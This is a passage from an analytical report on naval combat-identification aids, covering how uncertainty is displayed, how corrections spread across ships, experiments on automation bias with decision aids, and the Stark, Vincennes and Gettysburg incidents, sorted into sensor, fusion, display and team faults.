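A larger follow-up doesn't settle this either. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999) set out a plan to compare eight teams that had both the display and extra training with eight that had neither, so any difference between the groups could come from the training. Swiecki and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and found that commanders with the display and training talked more about what to do, while the others asked more questions to understand the situation.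 Counts of each kind of remark showed no significant difference between the groups. A network analysis of how remarks followed one another did find a significant difference, but it tested the groups along the axis it had chosen to separate them best, which makes a significant result easier to get.

After the 1996 experiment, officers asked to be able to override the software's threat assessments and priorities. Morrison and colleagues explain that officers often reach a provisional conclusion, such as a contact's priority, and then reason from it. COMDAT's undo function would suit this way of working, because an officer could reason from a provisional conclusion and later withdraw it.

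### Showing uncertainty and data quality

An officer has little reason to open an evidence panel for a contact that looks certain, so the main screen needs to show when a contact is uncertain. A technical report by DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, describes two general approaches. Designers can change the symbol's appearance, for instance by fading it, or add a shape such as an arrow. The report warns that either approach can clutter or obscure the information it is supposed to qualify.

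COMDAT's researchers measured this trade-off. They showed three levels of data quality by partly filling a small bar next to the symbol, by drawing a ring of varying size around it, or by changing the strength of the symbol's colour. Participants counted symbols of a given kind as fast as they could, and in another task rated the quality of the data behind a symbol:

| Method | Effect on finding symbols | How consistently people read the quality |
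|---|---|---|
| Bar | Smallest | Some disagreement |
| Ring | Slower and less accurate | Poorly |
| Colour strength | Much slower and less accurate | Most consistently |

Colour strength conveyed its message best but worked worst as part of a tactical display, presumably because a faded symbol is harder to spot. This is a problem because a poorly observed contact may be the one that most needs attention. Combining the methods by varying the colour of the bar or ring brought no improvement. The researchers recommended a small separate mark, such as the bar, that operators could switch off when the screen became crowded.

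They also concluded that a single mark could show only the overall quality of a contact's data. A contact's position, type, allegiance and the age of its last report can each be uncertain, and four marks per symbol would be unreadable. But a single mark combines uncertainties that call for different responses. In the two-bearing example, the only uncertainty is which aircraft carries the attack radar, but a half-filled bar might suggest that the position was poor.

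*Application of Cognitive Modeling to Tactical Scene Generation* (Sheffer and Vaughan, 1999) describes a prototype designed for American submarines that raised separate alerts for uncertainty about a contact's movement, its classification and the association of its data. When the operator acknowledged an alert, the software opened the relevant displays. For a possible collision, it marked the contact, drew an ellipse around its estimated position and brought up the sonar beams that contained it. Further steps, such as examining an alternative hypothesis, began only when the operator chose, so that the displays didn't change faster than a person could follow.

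This seems a better use of limited space than one general mark, because each alert leads the operator to evidence about a particular doubt. Experts wrote the sequences of displays in advance so operators didn't need to know every subsystem, though operators could change them.

An ellipse also needs a label giving the probability that it contains the contact. If errors in both directions follow a normal distribution, an ellipse drawn at one standard deviation contains the contact only 39 per cent of the time. To contain it 95 per cent of the time, the ellipse must be about 2.4 times as long and as wide. The ellipse should grow when reports stop. Two minutes after the last report, an aircraft flying at 480 knots could be anywhere within 16 nautical miles of its last reported position.

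The display can show only the uncertainty that the software has calculated. A misaligned sensor produces consistent reports, so its track gets a small ellipse and a full bar despite the error. DST Group lists the fusion process itself among the sources of uncertainty, so the "data quality" on a screen is an estimate by the same program that made the picture.

Some evidence suggests that displaying uncertainty improves judgement. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts were less inclined to favour evidence for their existing view when the display explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions. COMDAT's tests, by contrast, measured only whether people could find and read the symbols. Military systems still seem to display uncertainty poorly. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* criticises military decision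 aids for lacking an effective way to display it, and *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) still treats designing systems that show uncertainty as future work.

### What a correction should change

Suppose an officer looks at the bearings and decides that the attack radar belongs to aircraft B. By now the software has identified A as an attack aircraft, ranked it as the top threat and told two other ships. Changing A's label would fix only the most visible part of the mistake. A full correction would involve all of these:

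| Affected item | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The radar bearings | They move from A to B, with a record of who moved them, when and why |
| The types of A and B | The software recalculates both from the remaining evidence |
| Labels and rankings set by software | The software recalculates them |
| Labels set by people | The software asks those people to review them |
| Orders that relied on the old type | The software alerts whoever is responsible |
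| Other ships' pictures | A message withdraws the claim about A and reports the new one about B |

Labels that people assign need different treatment because the software may have no record of their reasons. An officer may have labelled A hostile because of the radar, in which case the label should be removed, or because A had ignored three warnings, in which case it should stay. If the software does not alert the officer, changing the label would override a human judgement and keeping it could preserve the mistake. The officer can quickly decide whether to keep the label if the software shows what has changed.

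Track numbers also need care. Morrison and colleagues call them the language of the operations room because crews use them in almost every spoken order. If an officer splits a merged track into two aircraft, one will keep the old number. Anyone who heard "cover 7036" a minute earlier may now be aiming at the wrong aircraft. The software should show both new tracks to everyone with an outstanding order on the old number and ask which aircraft the order was for.

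The mistake is harder to correct on other ships. If the data link carries only final labels, a receiving ship cannot tell which of its own conclusions depended on the mistake. The mistake can also come back if another ship has adopted the label "attack aircraft" for A and reports it as its own. The first ship's software could then count the report as new evidence, as with the 042 bearing that returned in another ship's track, and restore the identity its officer has just removed.

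Every shared claim needs a version number, as well as the pedigree that guards against double counting, so that a ship that receives a withdrawal can remove the old claim and anything it calculated from it, and ignore late copies. COMDAT's concept assumed that some ships in a formation would not have its software, and those ships would need to receive the withdrawal by ordinary message or voice call. The crew making the correction should be able to see which ships have acknowledged it, because until they all have, officers in the formation are working from different information under the same track number.

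A withdrawal should remove only the sender's own evidence. The officer who moved the radar to B may be wrong, and another ship may have a better bearing that puts it on A. If the correction overwrote every ship's label, the officer's mistake would spread as fast as the software's did and erase the evidence that could expose it.

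## Experiments on how people rely on identification aids

An officer can correct the tactical picture only after noticing an error in it. Errors are harder to notice when the software is usually right, because people check it less. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to report.

### Wrong cues and missing cues

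Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue, for instance by accepting the label "hostile" for an airliner. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid gave no cue, as when an operator overlooks an attacker that the software did not flag.

Complacency, a closely related problem, means monitoring the aid, or the data behind it, less closely than the aid's reliability warrants. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They study both at an aid's first failure after a run of correct answers. An officer can question a wrong cue that appears on the screen, but only someone still checking the original reports is likely to notice that a cue is missing.

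Following wrong advice is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an aid is right 99 times in 100, and an officer has ten seconds and no other evidence. Accepting its advice is justified trust, even on the one occasion when the advice is wrong. It is automation bias if the officer ignored evidence against the advice, such as a civil IFF reply. An experiment that measures automation bias therefore has to give people some way of telling that the advice is wrong. People make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject advice they should have followed.

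### What an alarm is worth when attackers are rare

How far an officer should trust an alarm depends partly on how many contacts are hostile. Suppose a ship meets 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. An aid catches 99 per cent of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

Correct alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The aid raises about 59 alarms, of which about 10 are right. This proportion, one in six, is the aid's positive predictive value. As with the French mine-hunting software, the overall accuracy of 95 per cent would not show how many of the alarms are false.

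The table compares three ways of using the aid. The second row assumes that the crew has no other way of finding attackers. The last row assumes that the crew has a second, independent source that correctly judges 90 per cent of contacts, whether hostile or harmless.

| What the crew does | Harmless contacts treated as hostile | Hostile contacts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alarm | 49.5 | 0.1 |
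| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 10 |
| Checks each alarm with the second source | 5.0 | 1.1 |

A crew that accepted every alarm would endanger five harmless contacts for each real attacker. Crews get into the habit of ignoring alarms because that is the right response five times out of six, but ignoring them all would discard nearly every warning of an attack. Checking each alarm against a second source is clearly better than either, though the second source will sometimes clear a real attacker, and the crew may not have time for 59 checks.

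If half of the contacts were hostile, about 95 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be right. This matters when interpreting the research, because targets are often far more common in experiments than attackers are at sea.

### Telling people about false alarms

One simple remedy is to tell people how often the aid is wrong. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 2021) tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university, who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. In some trials they worked alone, and in others an aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

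The aid had two settings. On the low setting, it gave false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. On the high setting, it gave false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. It classified 83 per cent of all images correctly on either setting. All participants used both settings, but only one group learned the false-alarm rate in advance.

Participants in the informed group trusted the aid more, but the effect was modest. Partial eta squared was .06, which means that the information explained about 6 per cent of the variation in trust that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The informed group also judged more consistently. When the aid raised more false alarms, the other group became more willing to report a mine, while the informed group did not change significantly.

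However, the information did not make anyone better at telling mines from the seabed, which is what a navy would care about most. On the high setting, participants classified 82 per cent of the images correctly with the aid, significantly fewer than the 84 per cent in later trials without it. Practice may explain some of the difference, since they classified only 70 per cent correctly in their first unaided trials.

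Even so, the result is disappointing, because a person who is right 84 per cent of the time and an aid that is right 83 per cent of the time should do better together if they make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, a person who gave the aid's answers the right weight could reach about 90 per cent.

The instructions also misstated the false-alarm rates as 12 and 24 per cent "of the trials". These figures applied only to images without a mine. Half the images contained one, so the true shares of all trials were 6 and 12 per cent. The informed group trusted the aid more even though its instructions overstated how often the aid gave false alarms.

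Knocton and colleagues describe a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore alarms after too many false ones, and note that people comply less as the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) falls. Their experiment was unlikely to produce this effect because half the images contained mines, so 87 per cent of the alarms were correct on the low setting and 79 per cent on the high one. If only one image in 100 had contained a mine, the figures would have been about 6 and 4 per cent. An operator who searches real seabed for weeks has far more reason to start ignoring the aid's boxes.

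### Nine countries and one aircraft task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of a military aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

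People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The fall at the top of the curve is based on few people. About three quarters of the sample scored below 0.31 on an AI background scale with a maximum of 1, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

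Changing an answer is also a poor measure of bias by itself, because it includes people who followed good advice as well as bad. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is more or less guessing loses little by accepting a suggestion. People who got every practice question right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

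The description of the adviser had a small effect. When participants read that the AI had undergone extensive testing, they changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They scored only the easier trials, in which participants could work out the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

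| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all scored trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all scored trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets made errors of commission less than half as often as the public. The difference is statistically significant after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, so the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft probably doesn't fully explain it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

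Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more familiar in between. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course and received a little course credit.

The last row of the table probably overstates how often both groups rejected good advice, which it puts at almost half the time. Each cadet did five easier trials and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 trials in all. The researchers scored 516, so the scored trials seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Since "following" advice meant switching to it, a cadet who was right and kept the answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

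The same feature may hide part of the difference in automation bias. Wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already given the same wrong answer, and this must have happened more often to the public, who were worse at the task. Counting only the trials in which advice could mislead people would probably show a larger difference.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission. When participants received no advice, they had no second chance to answer, so the researchers could not see whether people relax when an aid is silent.

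### How much experience protects

Medicine provides better evidence about experienced professionals than experiments on cadets do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

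| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are much larger than those in the aircraft experiments. The very experienced group did best, but wrong suggestions still cut its accuracy by 37 percentage points. Its normal accuracy was barely higher than the beginners', so experience seems to have helped these radiologists resist bad advice more than it helped them with the ratings.

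The review cautions against applying the figures directly to medical practice because the system was simulated, and they apply even less directly to a warship. But they make it hard to argue that an experienced watch officer would be immune to the same effect.

### Explanations and confidence displays

The evidence is mixed on whether giving reasons for advice reduces misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

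The base-rate example helps to explain why. Suppose each alarm comes with a reason, and the officer finds 90 per cent of the reasons convincing whether the alarm is right or wrong. An officer who acted only on convincing alarms would still be right one time in six. If the reasons were convincing for only 30 per cent of false alarms, but still for 90 per cent of true ones, the officer would be right 37.5 per cent of the time. An explanation is useful only if it is less convincing when the aid is wrong. "Closing, no IFF reply" does not help if the same words would appear beside an airliner with a broken transponder.

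The type of aid may matter too. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, about a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, distinguishes aids that only diagnose a situation from those that also advise what to do. Most earlier research on how reliability, difficulty and explanations affect people's reliance used only diagnostic aids. Its results may not hold for a system that recommends engaging a contact, because the officer then has to check both the diagnosis and the action. The TADMUS experiment used a mainly diagnostic display and did not compare the two types either.

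A confidence figure is quicker to read than an explanation, but an average can be badly misleading. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students classified ships and judged their headings through a simulated submarine periscope. Their aid gave fully correct advice on exactly half of the 96 images:

| Visibility | Share of advice that was correct |
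|---|---|
| Clear | 100% |
| Haze | 50% |
| Fog | 0% |

A display that showed "50 per cent" throughout would have been wrong in both clear weather and fog. The aid was also correct 67 per cent of the time at near range and 33 per cent at far range, which is possible only if, in haze, it was always right about near ships and always wrong about far ones. A student who worked out this pattern would have known exactly when to trust the aid. According to the paper's title, meaningful communication helped people match their trust to the aid's reliability, but superficial human-like features did not.

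Crews would therefore benefit more from knowing the conditions in which an aid fails than from a single score. Designers have to know those conditions first, and they probably often won't, because learned models have trouble with calibration in new conditions.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the software's answer. In both aircraft experiments all participants did this, and members of the public still followed wrong AI advice in 18 per cent of the scored trials that included it. Judging first therefore does not remove the bias. These experiments can't show whether it reduces the bias, because no participants saw the advice first.

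A proper test has to compare people who judge before seeing an AI system's assessment with people who judge after seeing it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes such a test, in which 150 people in Spain decided whether defendants were guilty with support from an AI system that gave wrong assessments. The researchers expected those who judged first to be more accurate. The participants were members of the public deciding criminal cases, which is very different from working in an operations room.

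The remedy would also be awkward to use on a ship, because the software would have to hold back its alarm until the officer had judged the contact. That delay is hard to justify for an aircraft five minutes away. It is more practical for slower questions, such as whether a distant radar contact is the frigate that the crew lost track of two hours ago. People can also cling to a first judgement. The Navy personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's studies kept their initial template and explained away the data that didn't fit, and some officers might dismiss an aid's correct answer in the same way.

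### Practising with an aid that fails

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People learn to distrust an aid by seeing it fail, and a highly accurate aid rarely fails. Improving an aid can therefore make its remaining errors more dangerous, because people are less likely to catch them.

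In the base-rate example, the aid misses one hostile contact per 10,000 contacts. An officer could serve for years without knowingly encountering such a miss, and would have no reason to doubt the aid when it gives no warning. Drills can expose officers to failures they don't see in real service, including missed contacts as well as false alarms. This seems a sensible use of simulators, though the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets' education covered technology and decision-making in general, and nobody has separated the effect of practising with faulty aids from the effect of the rest of that education.

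Such training could make crews distrust the aid too much. Horowitz and Kahn point to earlier research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. A drill in which the aid is wrong half the time would teach a crew to ignore a system that is nearly always right when it stays silent. Instructors should at least tell the crew afterwards how often the real aid fails, and in what conditions.

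### From students to crews under fire

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who faced no danger and had little at stake. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested trained soldiers, twelve military police who fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets but were not under fire themselves. Their rifles carried an identification system that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable, and they wore goggles that let through varying amounts of light. How well they could see made a significant difference, but with only twelve people the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

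A trained crew has advantages over students because its members know their equipment, can ask for more evidence and are accountable for the result. People who were better at the aircraft task changed their answers less often, and skill probably helps in an operations room too. But a crew under attack has less time and more to do, and may have spent the previous six hours watching the aid get everything right. The experiments give reason to expect that some trained people will follow wrong advice, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on a particular ship.

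These experiments also provide little evidence about teams. The participants in the mine and aircraft experiments worked alone, whereas in an operations room an identification operator, a supervisor and the air defence officer may all see the same label. If each of the three independently missed a wrong label 20 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the supervisor and the officer assumed that the operator had checked it, the team would still miss it 20 per cent of the time.

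## What went wrong aboard Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg

A team can miss an error that any one of its members could have caught. This happened in the operations rooms of three US warships, all staffed by trained people. In 1987, the crew of the frigate Stark treated an attacking aircraft as harmless. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet.

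The faults behind such incidents fall roughly into four kinds, which call for different remedies. In a sensor fault, equipment fails to detect something or measures it wrongly. In a fusion fault, software or an operator combines accurate reports incorrectly or fails to combine them. In a display fault, the system holds the right information but does not show it clearly to whoever needs it. In a human or team fault, someone misreads the information, fails to check it or fails to pass it on.

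### Stark, 17 May 1987

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack for the Navy, and the U.S. Navy Office of the Judge Advocate General (2018) has released his report with many passages blacked out. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes Sharp's report as more authoritative than a House committee's parallel inquiry, because the Navy questioned all the participants while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

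Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. A Navy briefer had told its crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. That evening an American radar aircraft tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south, and the destroyer Coontz relayed the fighter's position as track 2202.

| Local time | What the sensors and system held | What the crew believed or did |
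|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Track 2202, from outside the ship | The captain told the tactical action officer to watch it closely |
| 20:55 | No contact yet on Stark's own radar | The captain asked why, an operator changed the radar's range setting, and the captain soon left for his cabin |
| 21:01 | Stark's radar detected the aircraft | An operator began tracking it, but nobody told the captain |
| 21:03 | The aircraft was 43 nautical miles away | A petty officer asked to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait" |
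| 21:05 | The aircraft turned towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody in the operations room noticed |
| 21:07 | The aircraft fired its first missile | The tactical action officer noticed the turn and had someone call the captain's cabin, without an answer |
| 21:08 | The aircraft fired its second missile | An operator sent the first radio warnings |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | The ship had not fired a weapon or used a countermeasure |

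The attack killed 37 sailors.

The crew had enough information to be alarmed. The aircraft could carry the Exocet missile, which had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. Judging by the distances in the table, the aircraft came within that range at about 21:04, three minutes before it fired. The tactical action officer assumed the aircraft would fly past, no closer than 11 miles, although a petty officer had told him at 21:02 that it would pass within four. Both distances were well inside missile range, so neither should have reassured him. Meanwhile, the watch was collecting data for a routine report it would have to file about the aircraft.

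The ship's automatic tracker was out of order, and the captain had not formally reported the fault. The crew still had a track, because an operator followed the aircraft by hand continuously until the first missile hit. A working tracker might have drawn attention to the aircraft's turn.

The executive officer, the ship's second in command, was one of several people who could have stepped in. He had written authority to direct or relieve the tactical action officer. At 21:04 he walked into the operations room to discuss an administrative matter, saw that the tactical action officer was busy, and waited nearby without asking what was happening. When the tactical action officer finally sent an ensign to the unstaffed weapons control console, the executive officer was sitting at it and had to get up.

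The operator of the ship's close-in gun had gone to the toilet at 20:50. The captain and the tactical action officer believed the ship was at different levels of readiness. The lookout's call of "missile inbound" reached a sailor with a telephone headset in the operations room but not the officer in charge there.

### Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation of the Vincennes shootdown, and his team had the ship's data tapes. His findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

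Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airport. Iran had moved F-14 fighters there about a week earlier. The identification supervisor checked a list of airline flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

| Time (GMT) | What the sensors and system held | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet, with an IFF code in a mode that civil aircraft use | Several people thought they heard a report of F-14 activity |
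| 06:48 | The data link changed its track number from 4474 to 4131 | At least one operator noticed the change |
| 06:50 | The aircraft was climbing through 6,000 feet | The identification supervisor saw a military IFF code and reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | It was climbing through 7,000 feet, about 29 miles away | The ship announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and one officer suggested an airliner |
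| 06:52 | It reached 20 miles, still climbing | The captain decided not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | It was above 11,000 feet at 15 miles | An operator soon began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | It was at nearly 13,000 feet when the missiles left the ship | The captain had turned the firing key 17 seconds earlier |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship and killed all 290 people aboard.

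The IFF mistake came from the equipment's range gate, which limits replies to those from a chosen distance. The supervisor had to set this gate to interrogate an aircraft from his console. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed over the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply he saw, helped by atmospheric conditions that let radio signals travel unusually far. American intelligence linked the code in that reply with Iranian F-14s.

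Vincennes's main computer matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, and it correctly held only the civil-type code for the airliner throughout the flight. The supervisor's console also showed replies that the computer had not matched to any track, so he matched those to tracks in his head.

### The altitude that nobody checked

The most serious discrepancy concerns altitude. The recorded figures come from the ship's tapes, and the others from what operators later told investigators:

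| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | What one operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The middle column describes an airliner climbing normally, while the right-hand column describes an aircraft diving towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the command team, then began to report a descent. Between 20 and 30 seconds later, the captain decided to fire.

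Fogarty could not fully explain the error. He suggested that the coordinator might have swapped range and altitude when reading his display, or might have called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit. Some recollections may also have formed afterwards, since the falling airliner really was at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

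The track number change is another possible source. Vincennes first numbered the aircraft 4474, but the frigate Sides reported it as 4131, and the group adopted that number. Three minutes later, the British warship Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read the wrong aircraft's data, much as in a track swap.

Fogarty ruled out a crossover on the data link, because the system never held two aircraft under the number 4131. But an operator could still look up 4474, and one did so for five seconds at 06:52, when the friendly aircraft was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Both figures resemble errors in the crew's accounts. An operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet, and the ship's report after the shootdown gave its speed as 445 knots, although the tapes show 385. Someone who read 11,900 feet under the old number,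 4474, and then 9,000 under the new one, 4131, could honestly have concluded that the aircraft was diving. The match could also be a coincidence, and Fogarty's findings do not show that the reading reached anyone who reported a descent.

The correct altitude was available throughout on the console of the captain's main air defence adviser, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He later explained that he had worked with the people reporting and had no reason to doubt them. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

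The captain had given the job of directing the air battle to the adviser, who was also handling a busy radio circuit. This left the officer who normally coordinated air defence acting mainly as a console operator, and that officer had not finished qualifying for the post. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, wrote that the change had in effect removed a double check on information about aircraft.

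Sides, 18 miles from Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft, and two of its crew recalled correctly judging it to be a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. One remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The suggestion never reached Vincennes's captain, although he had tactical command of Sides by then.

The investigators' superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was closing on the ship and had not answered warnings. The captain had also held his fire at 20 miles, which suggests that he was still weighing the evidence. It is therefore impossible to know whether a correct altitude report would have stopped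 him from firing, though it would have removed one of the strongest signs of an attack.

The crew's error briefly became the official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor, but the tapes showed both statements were wrong.

### Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

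Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and the Marine Corps Times both quote it at length. The last two rows use GMT, in which the date was still 21 December.

| Time | State of the equipment | What the crews believed or did |
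|---|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | Gettysburg's IFF and its Link 16 data link failed repeatedly | Crew members did not properly report the failures up the chain of command |
| Evening before | Link 16 was down for about three hours | The Houthis answered American air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before firing | Gettysburg's crew had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land | Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
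| 23:25 to 23:26 | Two jets returning to the carrier carried the label "unknown" | The crew took them for anti-ship missiles, fired at both and targeted a third jet |
| Next few minutes | A lawyer on the group's staff saw friendly tracks on one of the supposed missiles | A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the group's battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes |

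One missile hit a jet serving as a tanker, after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a jet that had just refuelled from the tanker. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order would probably have come too late for either jet, though it could still have mattered for the third.

The sailors on watch did not know that their IFF was not working. The failure changes what a missing reply means. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft and none from enemy missiles. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If the equipment has failed, silence is equally likely from both and is no evidence of either. A crew that does not know about the failure will still treat silence as a sign of an enemy.

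Investigators concluded that Gettysburg's captain also had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The reassignment of the strike jets had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to object. His ship had taken no part in planning the strikes, and the air defence plan had not gone to every unit. The Marine Corps Times adds that distractions on watch contributed, but does not describe them.

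Part of the explanation is that Gettysburg and the carrier had rarely worked together. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. An official from the group told investigators that their joint training had been too short to find out what did not work and try something else.

The investigators called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

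By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million to correct faults in the Aegis combat system and had started 15 training initiatives. An officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem had affected other ships as well as cruisers. The crews of those ships may therefore have relied on the same faulty data without harm.

### Sorting the faults

| | Stark | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
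|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The ship's radar detected the aircraft an hour after the first outside warning | None that explains the error; the radar recorded the climb correctly | Reduced radar coverage, and radar trouble on the airborne early-warning aircraft |
| Fusion | The automatic tracker was out of order | A person gave the airliner another aircraft's IFF reply | IFF did not always match the group's shared tracks |
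| Display | Unclear from the released findings | No altitude on the large screens, and an IFF gate that did not move with the symbol | Old IFF data sometimes stayed on the screen |
| Human or team | The crew missed the turn and did not tell the captain about the radar contact | The crew reported a false descent, and the adviser did not check it | The crew misidentified the jets, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored |

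Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Stark's late radar contact may have resulted from a sensor fault or an unsuitable setting. The misplaced IFF gate on Vincennes was the supervisor's mistake, but the console made it an easy one because the gate did not move with the symbol. Whether this is classed as a human fault or a display fault determines whether the remedy is to retrain the operator or redesign the console.

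The public accounts of Gettysburg do not allow a firm division. They list several IFF failures, including replies that did not appear, were out of date or that the system did not match to a track, but do not show which of these affected the two jets.

People argued over blame for the Vincennes incident as soon as the findings leaked. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Pentagon sources blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. But the defence secretary announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe suggested that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, as the TADMUS display later did.

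### Backup from the rest of the team

"Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, and persisting until someone deals with it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists its absence on Gettysburg as one cause of the shootdown. Forceful backup is a form of human oversight, because a captain with a minute to decide can check very little alone.

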